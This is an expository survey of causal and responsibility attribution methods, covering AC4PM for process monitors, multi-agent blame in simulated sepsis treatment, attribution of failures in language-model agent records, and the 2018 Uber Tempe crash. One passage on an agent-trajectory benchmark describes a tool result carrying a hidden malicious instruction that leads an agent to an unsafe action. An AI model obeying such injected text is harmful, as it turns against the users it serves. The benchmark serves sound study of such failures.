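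Engineers already use actual causes to analyse failures. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) describes a tool in an IBM platform for checking hardware designs. When a design violates a requirement, the tool puts red dots on the recorded trace to mark the signals that caused the violation. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) look for the root causes of safety violations in embedded and cyber-physical systems. In the hardware case, the causal model can be built from the violated requirement because it is an explicit formula, but nobody has such a formula for how a hospital treats its patients.

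### Two fatal injuries, and a death that forestalled another

Yaacov and colleagues use medical examples to show that simple deletion can miss causes. In the first, a road accident causes both a catastrophic head injury and a ruptured aorta, either of which would have killed the patient. Deleting only one injury from the history doesn't prevent the death, so neither passes the but-for test.

Under the definition above, the two injuries together are the cause, because both have to change before the patient survives, and each injury is only part of a cause. Yaacov and colleagues criticise counterfactual explanations for suggesting that the two injuries together led to death without showing that each was enough. But their own definition also makes the pair the cause, and they deal with this by calling each part of a cause a "cause".

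In the second example, a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion. The transfusion also raised the patient's potassium to a level that would have been fatal a little later. The reaction pre-empted this other cause, so deleting the reaction doesn't prevent the death; the potassium would then have caused it.

The definition can separate the two if the model includes a variable for how the patient died. Let R be the reaction, K the high potassium, P death from potassium, and D death from any cause:

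P = 1 if K = 1 and R = 0

D = 1 if R = 1 or P = 1

In this case R = 1, K = 1, P = 0 and D = 1. If P is in the set W, so that it stays at 0, setting R to 0 makes D = 0, so the reaction is an actual cause. Setting K to 0 never prevents the death, whatever else stays fixed, so the potassium is not a cause. Changing R and K together would also prevent the death, but the pair fails AC3 because changing R is enough by itself.

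The result depends on including P. Without it, the model would be the same as for the two injuries, and the reaction and the potassium would count equally. Halpern (2014), *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, treats this dependence on the model as a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. An expert witness's statement about an actual cause is therefore incomplete without the model's variables and equations.

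Both examples concern what killed a patient, whereas AC4PM explains what a monitor predicted. If the trace contains both the reaction and the high potassium, the monitor receives them together, and neither stops the other from affecting the prediction. If either one alone is enough for the monitor to predict death, the prediction has two redundant causes, even though only one of them killed the patient.

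### Degree of responsibility

A cause that consists of many events seems to make each of them less important. The degree of responsibility turns this into a number. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give the form that suits the newer definition of cause:

responsibility of an event = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in the two sets. If several causes contain the event, one uses the cause and the set W with the smallest sum. An event that belongs to no cause gets 0. In the examples above, each injury gets 1/2 because X has two members. The allergic reaction also gets 1/2, since X and W have one member each, and the potassium gets 0.

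Suppose a short log records that a patient arrived by ambulance, had a blood culture taken and received antibiotics through a drip. Other patients may instead walk in, have a simple blood count or receive tablets. Suppose also that each step can vary without affecting the others, and that the monitor predicts intensive care for anyone who came by ambulance and had either a culture or a drip.

| Event | Smallest cause that contains it | Responsibility |
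|---|---|---|
| ambulance | ambulance | 1 |
| blood culture | culture and drip | 1/2 |
| drip | culture and drip | 1/2 |

If the patient had walked in, the monitor would not have predicted intensive care, so arriving by ambulance has the highest possible responsibility score. Changing the culture or the drip alone would not change the prediction, but changing both would.

These numbers don't measure fault. A score of 1 for the ambulance means only that the prediction would have been different without it, not that anyone was wrong to call it. As Chockler and Halpern explain in *Responsibility and Blame*, the definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the person who acted, both of which matter morally. The score also doesn't depend on whether the prediction was correct or harmed anyone. Dividing responsibility among people requires further definitions.

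### Histories that the process can produce

Earlier causal models for images treated the inputs as independent of each other. This doesn't suit a process, because changing an early step may change everything that follows. In the model of Yaacov and colleagues, each event may depend on all earlier ones, and the monitor's output depends on the whole trace. Unrecorded background factors determine the rest.

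They also consider only traces that the process can produce. Suppose organ failure always leads to cardiac arrest, which always leads to death. Removing the cardiac arrest from a trace but keeping the organ failure might change the monitor's prediction, but no patient would have such a history. This is the same problem as the refund for a lamp that nobody had bought.

The drawback of this restriction is that it rules out a change that the definition of an actual cause permits. If the cardiac arrest could be changed separately, it would pass the but-for test for the patient's death, and most doctors would agree that it was a cause. Because the restriction prevents that change, the organ failure gets all the responsibility.

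The restriction also rules out the test for pre-emption. To show that the allergic reaction caused the death, we had to imagine a patient who had lethal potassium and no reaction but didn't die of the potassium, and no real process produces that history. Chockler and Halpern mention the same difficulty and note that one may want to exclude such unreasonable situations.

Yaacov and colleagues leave W empty. They argue that holding earlier events fixed makes no difference, since these keep their values anyway, and that holding later events fixed could interrupt the effects of the change or produce an impossible trace. They also add no variables beyond the events and the output. But identifying the pre-empted cause required both an additional variable and a non-empty W. AC4PM therefore cannot handle pre-emption, one of the problems that motivated it.

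When W is empty, a set of events meets the conditions if changing the whole set reverses the prediction but changing only part of it does not. Counterfactual searches on networks look for very similar sets. AC4PM differs mainly in that it combines many such sets into one ranking and takes its alternatives from traces that the process has produced or could plausibly produce.

### The algorithm

AC4PM needs the trace to be explained, the monitor, a set of recorded traces and a simulator that generates new ones. The simulator in the experiments is a neural network trained to predict the next event from the events so far. The algorithm works as follows:

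1. It records the monitor's prediction for the original trace.
2. It uses the simulator to generate k traces similar to the original, and adds them to the recorded ones.
3. It runs the monitor on every trace in this collection.
4. It sets the score of each event in the original trace to 0.
5. It goes through the collection and skips every trace that has the same prediction as the original. The remaining steps apply to each of the others.
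6. It looks for the shortest opening part of that trace that guarantees the different prediction. A part counts as a guarantee if every trace in the collection that begins in the same way has this prediction.
7. It compares this part with the start of the original. The events of the original that differ form the candidate cause S.
8. It checks whether any other trace that reverses the prediction has a candidate cause that is a smaller part of S. If so, it discards S.
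9. If S survives, each event in S gets the score 1/(1 + |S|), unless it already has a higher one.

After the last trace it returns the scores.

In the hospital example, suppose the collection contains all eight combinations of the three steps. The monitor never predicts intensive care for patients who walk in, so for them the first event alone guarantees the prediction, and S contains only the ambulance. For a patient who came by ambulance, had a blood count and got tablets, the ambulance alone doesn't guarantee the prediction. Neither do the ambulance and the blood count together, because the monitor predicts intensive care for another patient who had both and then a drip. The algorithm therefore needs all three steps, and S contains the culture and the drip. These sets are the same as in the table above.

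If the tool compares traces position by position, as the model implies, an extra event near the start would shift every later event by one position. Many events might then count as changed even though the staff did the same things in the same order.

### When the collection has a gap

The result changes if the collection contains no patient who had a blood count and then a drip. "Ambulance, blood count" then appears to guarantee that the monitor won't predict intensive care, so S contains only the culture. The culture gets the same score as the ambulance and the drip gets 0, even though the monitor hasn't changed and still treats the culture and the drip exactly alike.

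There are at least two possible reasons for this gap. The hospital's staff may start a drip because they have taken a culture, and never without one. If so, the new scores are right under the causal model, since this patient would have got tablets without the culture. Alternatively, patients who get a drip without a culture may exist but be rare, and neither the records nor the simulator happened to include one. The scores would then be wrong because the sample is too small.

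The third possibility is that doctors order both the culture and the drip for severely ill patients. Severity is then a confounder that the log doesn't record. Without the culture, this patient would still have been severely ill and received the drip, so the prediction would have stayed the same. The culture alone is not an actual cause, but the algorithm reports it as one.

This example also contradicts Yaacov and colleagues' claim that, with access to all traces the process can produce, the algorithm's candidate causes always satisfy AC1 and AC2. Their proof assumes that these traces include what would have happened to this patient after the change. In the severity example they don't, however much data is collected, because nobody in the hospital ever has a blood count followed by a drip. The claim holds only if every altered beginning continues in a way that the process also produces without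 interference.

An investigator who only wants to explain the monitor can avoid the problem by testing the monitor directly on the missing combination. The test would show that the culture and the drip are interchangeable for the monitor. AC4PM's scores combine the monitor's response to events with the order in which those events usually occur at the hospital, which comes from records.

### Two formulas for one score

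The paper defines responsibility as 1/(|X| + |W|), but its algorithm assigns 1/(1 + |S|). Since S takes the place of X and W is empty, the definition would give 1/|S|. The algorithm therefore gives the ambulance a responsibility of 1/2 instead of 1, and the culture and the drip 1/3 each instead of 1/2.

The additional 1 may come from Chockler and Halpern's original definition, in which responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that have to change before the outcome depends on the event. The 1 stands for the event itself. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that this definition assumed a cause is always a single event. S already includes the event, so using |S| for k counts it twice. Chockler gives an example of a computer system that must eventually grant every request. One request is followed by three grants, any of which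 satisfies the requirement. Each grant has a responsibility of 1/3, but AC4PM's formula would give 1/4.

The definition and the algorithm rank the same candidate causes in the same order, because both scores fall as S grows, but the ratios between the scores differ. The ambulance is twice as responsible as the culture by the definition, and one and a half times as responsible by the algorithm. The algorithm also gives no event a score above 1/2, so a reader might think that an event which decided the prediction alone had shared the responsibility with another. The published comparisons use only the ranking, so the choice of formula doesn't affect them.

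Leaving out W can change the ranking. In the transfusion example, the full definition gives the reaction a responsibility of 1/2 and the potassium 0. With W empty, the two together become a minimal cause and get the same score. Yaacov and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification may overestimate some responsibilities, and plan to include W in later work.

### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

The benchmark comes from *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017), which sets 24 prediction tasks based on nine real event logs. One log is private, and Yaacov and colleagues used the 22 public datasets. These have between 220 and 129,615 traces each, with up to 396 event types and up to 1,814 events per trace.

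For each dataset, the researchers trained two monitors, a neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. They sampled ten test cases that the monitor had predicted correctly and explained each one ten times with different random seeds. AC4PM used the training data plus 100 simulated traces. They compared it with LIME, which varies the input at random and fits a simple model to the monitor's outputs, and with a version of SHAP.

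Stability measures how similar the ten explanations of a case are. To measure length, the researchers added events in order of importance until every case in the dataset that shared those events had the same prediction. The explanation's length is the fraction of the trace this required.

SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which AC4PM did better than each rival method, based on the published figures.

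| AC4PM compared with | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: more stable | 17 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| LIME: shorter | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| LIME: faster | 8 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| SHAP: more stable | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| SHAP: shorter | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| SHAP: faster | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

AC4PM's explanations are shorter than LIME's. On one dataset, its explanations for the neural network covered 9% of the trace, while LIME's covered 89%. SHAP's explanations were shorter than AC4PM's in 11 of the 20 comparisons where SHAP finished, so the results don't support Yaacov and colleagues' description of AC4PM's explanations as consistently smaller. SHAP was also more stable in 13 of the 20, with one tie. AC4PM's advantage over SHAP is that it finished on every dataset and took less time where both finished.

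AC4PM took from 0.03 seconds to more than 11 minutes per explanation. On the dataset where it took longest, LIME needed about 41 seconds. Neither delay matters much for a single disputed decision.

The paper's conclusion also claims that explanations become more precise as the sample grows. The published tables contain no measure of precision, and all their results use the same 100 additional traces.

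### Why stable and short explanations can be wrong

AC4PM is stable largely because it uses the same recorded traces in every run, and only the simulated ones vary with the seed. The largest dataset, on traffic fines, has about 103,700 training traces, so a new seed changes roughly one trace in a thousand. AC4PM's stability scores there were 0.98 and 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. A procedure that always named the first event would score at least as well. If a gap in the records causes AC4PM to assign too much responsibility to the blood culture, it will repeat the mistake in every run.

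The measure of length has a different weakness. In one dataset, 577 cases have 576 different traces, so two or three unusual events may be enough to single out one case. No other case can then contradict the prediction, and the explanation passes the test even if the monitor ignored those events. Yaacov and colleagues found that AC4PM's explanations were shorter for processes with more types of event, and suggested that predictions for these processes depend on more specific patterns. But the explanations could also be shorter because fewer cases are left to contradict them. A ranking that put the rarest events first would be a useful comparison.

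Testing whether the explanations are correct would require a monitor whose rule is known, like the one in the hospital example. Yaacov and colleagues leave the comparison with known explanations to future work. The comparison should include wrong predictions, which their experiments left out.

The simulator matters most when there are few recorded traces. In the smallest dataset, adding 100 simulated traces to about 176 recorded ones makes more than a third of the collection artificial. The simulator learns from the same records as the monitor, so it is unlikely to produce kinds of cases missing from them. Anyone offering AC4PM's scores as evidence would have to preserve the recorded traces, the simulator and the seed along with the monitor, because a different collection can produce different causes for the same prediction.

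### Explanation trees over time

AC4PM returns a score for each event but doesn't show how one event led to another. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) presents T-SCE, a method that does. It answers questions such as "Why is Hans's health below average?" with a tree. The question is at the root, the direct causes of Hans's low health branch off from it, and each cause branches into its own causes, back to a chosen depth in time.

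The method requires a causal graph with a positive or negative weight on each arrow. It compares every value with a statistic for the population, such as the average. It describes a cause as a reason ("because") if the cause pushes in the direction of the value to be explained, and otherwise as an obstacle ("although"). For Hans, it reports that his health is poor mostly because it was poor the year before and because he is old, although his nutrition is good. If the same pattern holds for several years, the method combines those years in one sentence. It can also list the effects of an event.

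The procedure never changes a value and recalculates the outcome, so "because" doesn't mean that the outcome would otherwise have been different. For example, Dhami and Kersting generate artificial data with formulas that set nutrition to 0.5 times age, and health to 0.6 times nutrition minus 0.2 times age, and each year's value also depends on the year before. An additional year of age lowers health by 0.2 directly but raises it by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through nutrition. Once these effects have built up, older people are healthier on average, and Hans's health would be about one point lower if he had always been ten years younger. The tree still lists his high age as a reason for his poor health, because the procedure evaluates each arrow separately.

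For the same reason, a tree can't identify a pre-empted cause. If the graph had arrows to death from both the allergic reaction and the potassium, the tree would include both as reasons.

Dhami and Kersting also explain the behaviour of an agent in a simple computer game, where it can collect a power-up and attack an enemy. They recorded 500 games and learned a separate graph for each of three situations, depending on whether the power-up and the enemy were still present. They used several methods, including Granger tests, and assumed "for the moment" that the results were causal. In an actual dispute, each arrow in a graph would need a justification, because the finished explanations present the causes as facts, without the caveat that the graphs were only assumed to be causal.

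## Several decision makers: dividing responsibility for an outcome

When several people or programs act in turn, each responds to what the others have done, so changing one action also changes later ones. An event log can show that a patient received a drip, but not what the staff would have done next if the patient had received tablets. Dividing responsibility for the outcome requires deciding how to treat those responses. It also requires knowing what caused the patient to live or die, rather than what caused a monitor's prediction.

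Stelios Triantafyllou, Goran Radanovic and their colleagues have studied this problem in several papers since 2021. Their main example is a computer simulation in which a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They model the treatment as a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step, each agent chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state, the agents' actions and chance.

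### Rerunning one patient's history

In a smaller example, an AI system gives a patient either a standard or a broad antibiotic in the first hour. In the second hour, a clinician decides whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The numbers in the table are invented and show how many of 100 patients survive.

| | No vasopressor | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard antibiotic | 40 | 70 |
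| Broad antibiotic | 50 | 90 |

A clinician gives a vasopressor only after an AI system chooses a broad-spectrum antibiotic. The AI system chose the standard antibiotic, the clinician gave no vasopressor, and the patient died. Would the patient have lived if the AI system had chosen the broad-spectrum antibiotic?

The clinician would then have given the vasopressor, and 90% of patients survive with both drugs. But this patient died under a treatment that saves 40%, and so was probably harder to save than most. Suppose each patient has a random number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and survives if it is below the survival rate in the table for their treatment. This patient's number must have been above 40. With the same number and both drugs, the patient would survive if it is below 90, which has a probability of 50/60, or 83%.

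In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) do the same for longer histories. They infer from the record which chance events could have produced it, draw one possible set of these events, replace a single action, and recompute every later state and action using the same set. They repeat this 100 times and average the outcomes.

The calculation assumes that the same patients are hard to save under every treatment. Survival figures can't confirm this. Adding the vasopressor to the standard antibiotic raises survival from 40 to 70 patients in 100, so under this assumption it would have had a 30/60, or 50%, chance of saving this patient. But the figures would be the same if the vasopressor saved all 60 patients who would otherwise die and killed 30 of the 40 who would otherwise live. In that case it would certainly have saved this patient.

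The general version of the assumption, noise monotonicity, requires an ordering of the possible outcomes in which a higher chance number never leads to a lower outcome, whatever came before. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify the counterfactuals they need if the chance events behind different states and actions are independent. Independence fails if, for example, an unrecorded symptom influences both the clinician's choice and the patient's survival.

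### Effects that pass through another agent

In the example, choosing the broad antibiotic would have raised this patient's chance of survival from 0 to 83%. Much of that gain depends on the clinician's response. To measure how much, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of the history:

1. The AI system's action is changed, and everyone responds as they naturally would. Here the clinician gives the vasopressor.
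2. Everything happens as recorded.
3. The AI system acts as recorded, but the clinician repeats the actions from the first version.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third and second versions. The third version combines the standard antibiotic with the vasopressor, so the effect is 50 percentage points.

One might expect the other 33 points to be the effect of the broad antibiotic without the vasopressor. But that effect is only 10/60, or 17 points, because the two drugs work better together. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, solve this by measuring the second part in reverse. They start from the changed history, keep the clinician's response, and take away the direct influence of the changed action on the patient. Survival falls from 83% to 50%, a change of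 −33 points. Their theorem is

total effect = effect through the agents − reverse effect through the states

which here gives 83 = 50 − (−33). The theorem always holds, but the order matters. Measuring the antibiotic first would have credited it with 17 points and the clinician's response with 67.

When several agents respond, their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. The 2024 paper therefore uses Shapley values, computed over agents instead of inputs, to divide the joint effect among them.

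### The sepsis simulations

In the full simulation, the patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. The eight treatments are the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The AI system recommends one in each round, and the clinician can accept it or substitute another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. To give the clinician a reason to intervene, the researchers trained the AI system on slightly wrong probabilities, which made it recommend vasopressors too rarely.

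In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted a recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had used a vasopressor instead of ventilation, treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Changes in what the clinician and the AI system would have done afterwards account for 45.6% of this effect, and changes in the patient's condition account for the other 54.4%.

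Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the second part among the later states of the patient. A state gets a large share if knowing its chance events would make the size of the effect much more certain. In this case, step 13 gets nearly all of the second part. An investigator can use this to decide which moment to reconstruct most carefully, but can't conclude from it that the staff did anything wrong then.

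In the 2023 paper, researchers collected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 points. They varied the clinician's trust, meaning the probability that the clinician accepts a recommendation. Even at a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI system's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points, so a better recommendation would often have helped largely because the clinician would have acted differently. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

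A clinician who never intervenes gets a share of zero by definition, because they have no different actions to repeat. This is still a useful check, because an older measure of effects along causal paths gave such a clinician a positive share. Both policies were trained in the simulator, so the results don't show how real clinicians respond to an AI system. The results also cover only unusually decisive actions.

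The researchers tested the monotonicity assumption in a simpler simulation, where six agents move through a graph and the correct answers are known. Assuming the wrong ordering could cause large errors, but reversing the correct ordering did little harm, as expected, because the reversed ordering matches up the same outcomes. In the sepsis simulation the correct ordering is unknown, and five randomly chosen orderings gave similar average patterns. These averages can hide how much the result for one patient changes with the ordering, so a report on a single death should give the range of results under different orderings.

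The AI system's share also depends on how the simulation records decisions. When the clinician accepts a recommendation, the simulation counts the treatment as the AI system's action. If it instead recorded the clinician as choosing every treatment, including those copied from the AI system, the AI system would get no share, because its actions would reach the patient only through the clinician's. The 2024 paper has a similar case, in which a language model plans deliveries for two simulated robots. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up the wrong object, the planner sent it to a different destination. The planner's share was zero because it can't affect the surroundings directly. It would be odd to apply this result to a supervisor, since an agent that only gives orders can never get a share of such an effect.

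### Rules for dividing blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), the first paper in the series, evaluates policies over many cases instead of explaining one history. It measures how much better the agents could have done together and divides that shortfall among them.

In the antibiotic example, 40 of 100 patients survive because the AI system always chooses the standard antibiotic. With the best policies 90 would survive, so the shortfall is 50. Let Δ_S be the number of additional survivors if the agents in group S acted as well as possible while the others kept their policies. Three of the rules in the paper are, for two agents:

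- Marginal contribution: agent i gets Δ_i.
- Shapley value: agent i gets ½Δ_i + ½(Δ − Δ_j), where j is the other agent and Δ is the whole shortfall.
- Average participation: agent i gets ⅓(Δ_i + ½Δ), if both agents can make a difference.

If the AI system alone improved, it would choose the broad antibiotic, the clinician would add the vasopressor, and 50 more patients would survive. If the clinician alone improved instead, 30 more would survive. With a second clinician who never gives a vasopressor, improving the AI system alone could save only 10 more patients, while improving the clinician alone could still save 30.

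| Rule | First clinician: AI system / clinician | Second clinician: AI system / clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 50 / 30 | 10 / 30 |
| Shapley value | 35 / 15 | 15 / 35 |
| Average participation | 25 / 18.3 | 11.7 / 18.3 |

With the first clinician, the blame assigned under marginal contribution adds up to 80 deaths, although only 50 were avoidable. Under the Shapley value, it adds up to exactly 50. Under average participation, it adds up to only 43.3 with the first clinician and 30 with the second.

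Each patient gets the same treatment from either clinician, because the AI system never chooses the broad antibiotic, and the same patients die. Yet the second clinician's blame, as measured by the Shapley value, is more than twice the first's. The clinicians differ only in what they would have done if the AI system had chosen the broad antibiotic. One can defend the difference in blame because the first clinician was ready to respond well, or object that nobody should be blamed more for a policy that works equally well in practice.

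Triantafyllou and colleagues turn that objection into a requirement called performance monotonicity: an agent's blame must not rise if it adopts a policy that does at least as well, given what the others do. Marginal contribution meets this requirement, and average participation meets a weaker version. They also consider three familiar requirements: blame should add up to the shortfall (efficiency), agents who contribute equally should get equal blame (symmetry), and an agent who makes no difference should get none (invariance).

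No rule can satisfy all four, as a small change to the example proves. Suppose 90 patients survive with both the broad antibiotic and the vasopressor, and 40 with any other combination. The first clinician can't improve the result whatever the AI system does, so invariance requires that this clinician get zero blame. With the second clinician, neither agent could save any more patients alone, so symmetry and efficiency require blame of 25 each. But both clinicians do equally well with the AI system as it is, so performance monotonicity requires them to receive equal blame, not zero and 25.

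The choice of rule also affects the total blame assigned. In one experiment, four agents had to take up a formation that required at least a certain number of them to choose a particular action, and none did. When one agent would have been enough, marginal contribution assigned total blame that exceeded the shortfall. When two were necessary, it assigned none, because no agent could have fixed the problem alone. The Shapley value assigned total blame equal to the shortfall in both cases.

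An investigator often has to estimate the agents' policies from records. The paper proposes that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, and names this requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to punishing one innocent person. An investigator can meet the requirement by computing an agent's blame under every plausible policy and taking the lowest value. In the experiments, using a single best estimate typically assigned agents too much blame, while taking the lowest value assigned less blame as uncertainty grew. A report that uses the lowest value may therefore leave much of the harm unassigned.

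### Counting actions that nobody took

For a single history, one can also divide responsibility by starting from the actual causes of the outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the definition of actual cause to agents who may each see only part of the situation. It shows that the usual definitions give wrong results when agents respond to one another.

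In one example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and always uses the second if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity, and the victim dies. Changing the first action alone wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would use the second opportunity. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore the combination of poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time, although it is strange to call not poisoning the water part of the cause of death.

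Under the new definition, an action can belong to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered history. The assassin would have found clean water instead of poisoned water at the second opportunity, so the assassin's action then is a background condition and the first poisoning is the cause.

Chockler and Halpern's rule for the degree of responsibility also counts the background condition, so it gives the assassin 1/2. Without a second plan, the assassin would get 1, so planning another attempt halves the responsibility for the first. The 2022 paper proposes rules that leave out an agent's own background conditions, so the assassin gets 1 either way. Chockler and Halpern's rule would have the same problem with an AI system that repeated a harmful recommendation whenever a clinician rejected it.

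The opposite error can occur when a definition ignores how one agent would respond to another's choice. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin's action were held fixed. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the new definition does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause.

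Such cases were common when the researchers simulated Goofspiel, a card game. In a version with 12 actions per game, most games had at least two actions that Halpern's definition counted as parts of causes even though the player would have had different information. Correcting for both kinds of problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change between 50% and 112%, depending on the rule. The simulations used another assumption about chance events, counterfactual stability, which excludes some implausible counterfactuals but isn't enough to identify the answer from data. Checking every combination of actions takes a lot of computing, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to look for causes, much as CoDy does for events in a network.

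### Which step made a language-model system fail

Systems built from language models also act in many steps. A model reads an instruction, calls a tool, reads the result, and may pass work to another model. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for identifying the agent or step responsible for a failed task, including Who&When (2025) and TraceElephant (2026). *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the broader problem of identifying which earlier part of the record led to a particular action, whether that action was successful, unsafe or a refusal.

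The benchmark contains more than 1,300 records from existing tests of AI agents. Each record has a label for one primary component, described as the root cause. Some unsafe actions also have a chain of further components that passed on information or carried out intermediate steps. For example, a tool returns text containing a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent takes an intermediate step before performing the unsafe action. The text is the primary component, and the intermediate step belongs to the chain.

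A language model helped produce the labels, and people then reviewed them. Reviewing a proposed label is weaker than labelling independently, because the proposal can influence the reviewer. Requiring exactly one root cause also hides ambiguity. If two malicious texts were each enough to produce the unsafe action, choosing either as the root cause would be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues chose a single cause partly because allowing a list of equal causes would make annotators less consistent. But annotators may agree on one cause even when there were several.

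The benchmark scores a method by how well its ranking matches these labels. Chen and colleagues tried two simple methods, one that measures how much each component adds as the record unfolds and one that removes components one at a time. They report that performance differed greatly between types of case. Removal is an intervention, so it could be used to test the labels, but the benchmark only scores it against them. If removing the supposed root cause makes no difference, the benchmark counts this against the removal method, even though the label could be wrong.

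The result of removing text also depends on what happens to later steps. If one deletes the malicious text but keeps the intermediate step it produced, the agent may still perform the unsafe action, and the text will seem irrelevant. To measure the text's total effect, one has to let the agent generate the later steps again, several times if its output varies by chance. Keeping or regenerating the later steps is the same choice as repeating the clinician's recorded actions or letting the clinician respond.

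Computer network engineers have combined removal with expert labels. In *NETCAUSE*, Chraim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,500 incidents at a cloud provider to predict how faults spread. To find the cause of a new incident, they remove one fault at a time from its history and measure how much the model's predictions change. On 31 incidents labelled by experts, this method was 16.1% more accurate than a set of fixed rules. If that figure is in percentage points, it corresponds to five incidents. The main test counted an answer as correct if it included at least one of the experts' causes. That is often enough to choose a repair, but not to divide responsibility. The removals also take place in the learned model, not in the network itself.

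### Contribution, blame and liability

A causal contribution measures how much an action, or an agent's response to it, changed the outcome. Blame usually also depends on what the agent knew or should have foreseen. The 2021 paper uses "blame" for a share of the shortfall, regardless of what the agents believed, so its numbers are closer to causal contributions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest how to get from causal contribution to blame in the sepsis case. If we could expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how the AI system would respond later, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. This combines the 54.4% that passed through the patient's condition with 19.1% for the clinician's own later actions. The other 26.5% comes from the AI system's later actions.

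The AI system recommended ventilation at step 10, but the calculation changes only the clinician's decision to accept that advice, so the 26.5% doesn't measure how far the system was at fault. Assessing the advice would require changing the recommendation and letting the clinician respond. The 73.5% also depends on a judgement about what a clinician should foresee, which no simulation can provide. For example, a clinician who had worked with the system for years might reasonably be expected to anticipate its next recommendation.

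A rerun history could help a court apply the but-for test, but to decide legal liability the court may also have to determine what duty the clinician owed the patient and whether the treatment fell below an acceptable standard. It may hold someone liable who took none of the recorded actions, such as the hospital or the company that supplied the AI system. Adding that company to the simulation as another agent wouldn't settle its liability, because its most important decisions, about training, testing and warnings, came before the first recorded step.

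## The 2018 Tempe crash: what investigators could establish from the records

Investigators of a real death have only what machines and cameras happened to store, whereas researchers can rerun a simulated patient's history as often as they like. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat.

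The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. A supporting document, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, covers the software. Some findings come directly from the logs, while others follow from the software's written design or depend on what would have happened under different conditions.

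### The last six seconds

The SUV was in the right-hand lane. Herzberg came from the median on its left and crossed two turning lanes and the left lane before the SUV hit her. The table shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her. Lidar measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none |
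| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle (lidar) | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle (lidar) | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle (lidar) | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle (lidar) | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other (lidar) | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
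| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle (lidar) | in the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle (lidar) | in the SUV's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software treated the situation as an emergency but waited one second before responding. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The SUV had started slowing earlier because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

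A camera inside the SUV showed that Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before.

The system's first classification of Herzberg depends on whether radar detections are included. According to ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, the preliminary report listed the classifications in the order unknown object, vehicle, bicycle. The final report starts with "vehicle" because it includes the radar, which detected Herzberg 0.4 seconds before the lidar did.

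### How the software lost her path

The software's design explains the predictions in the last column. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

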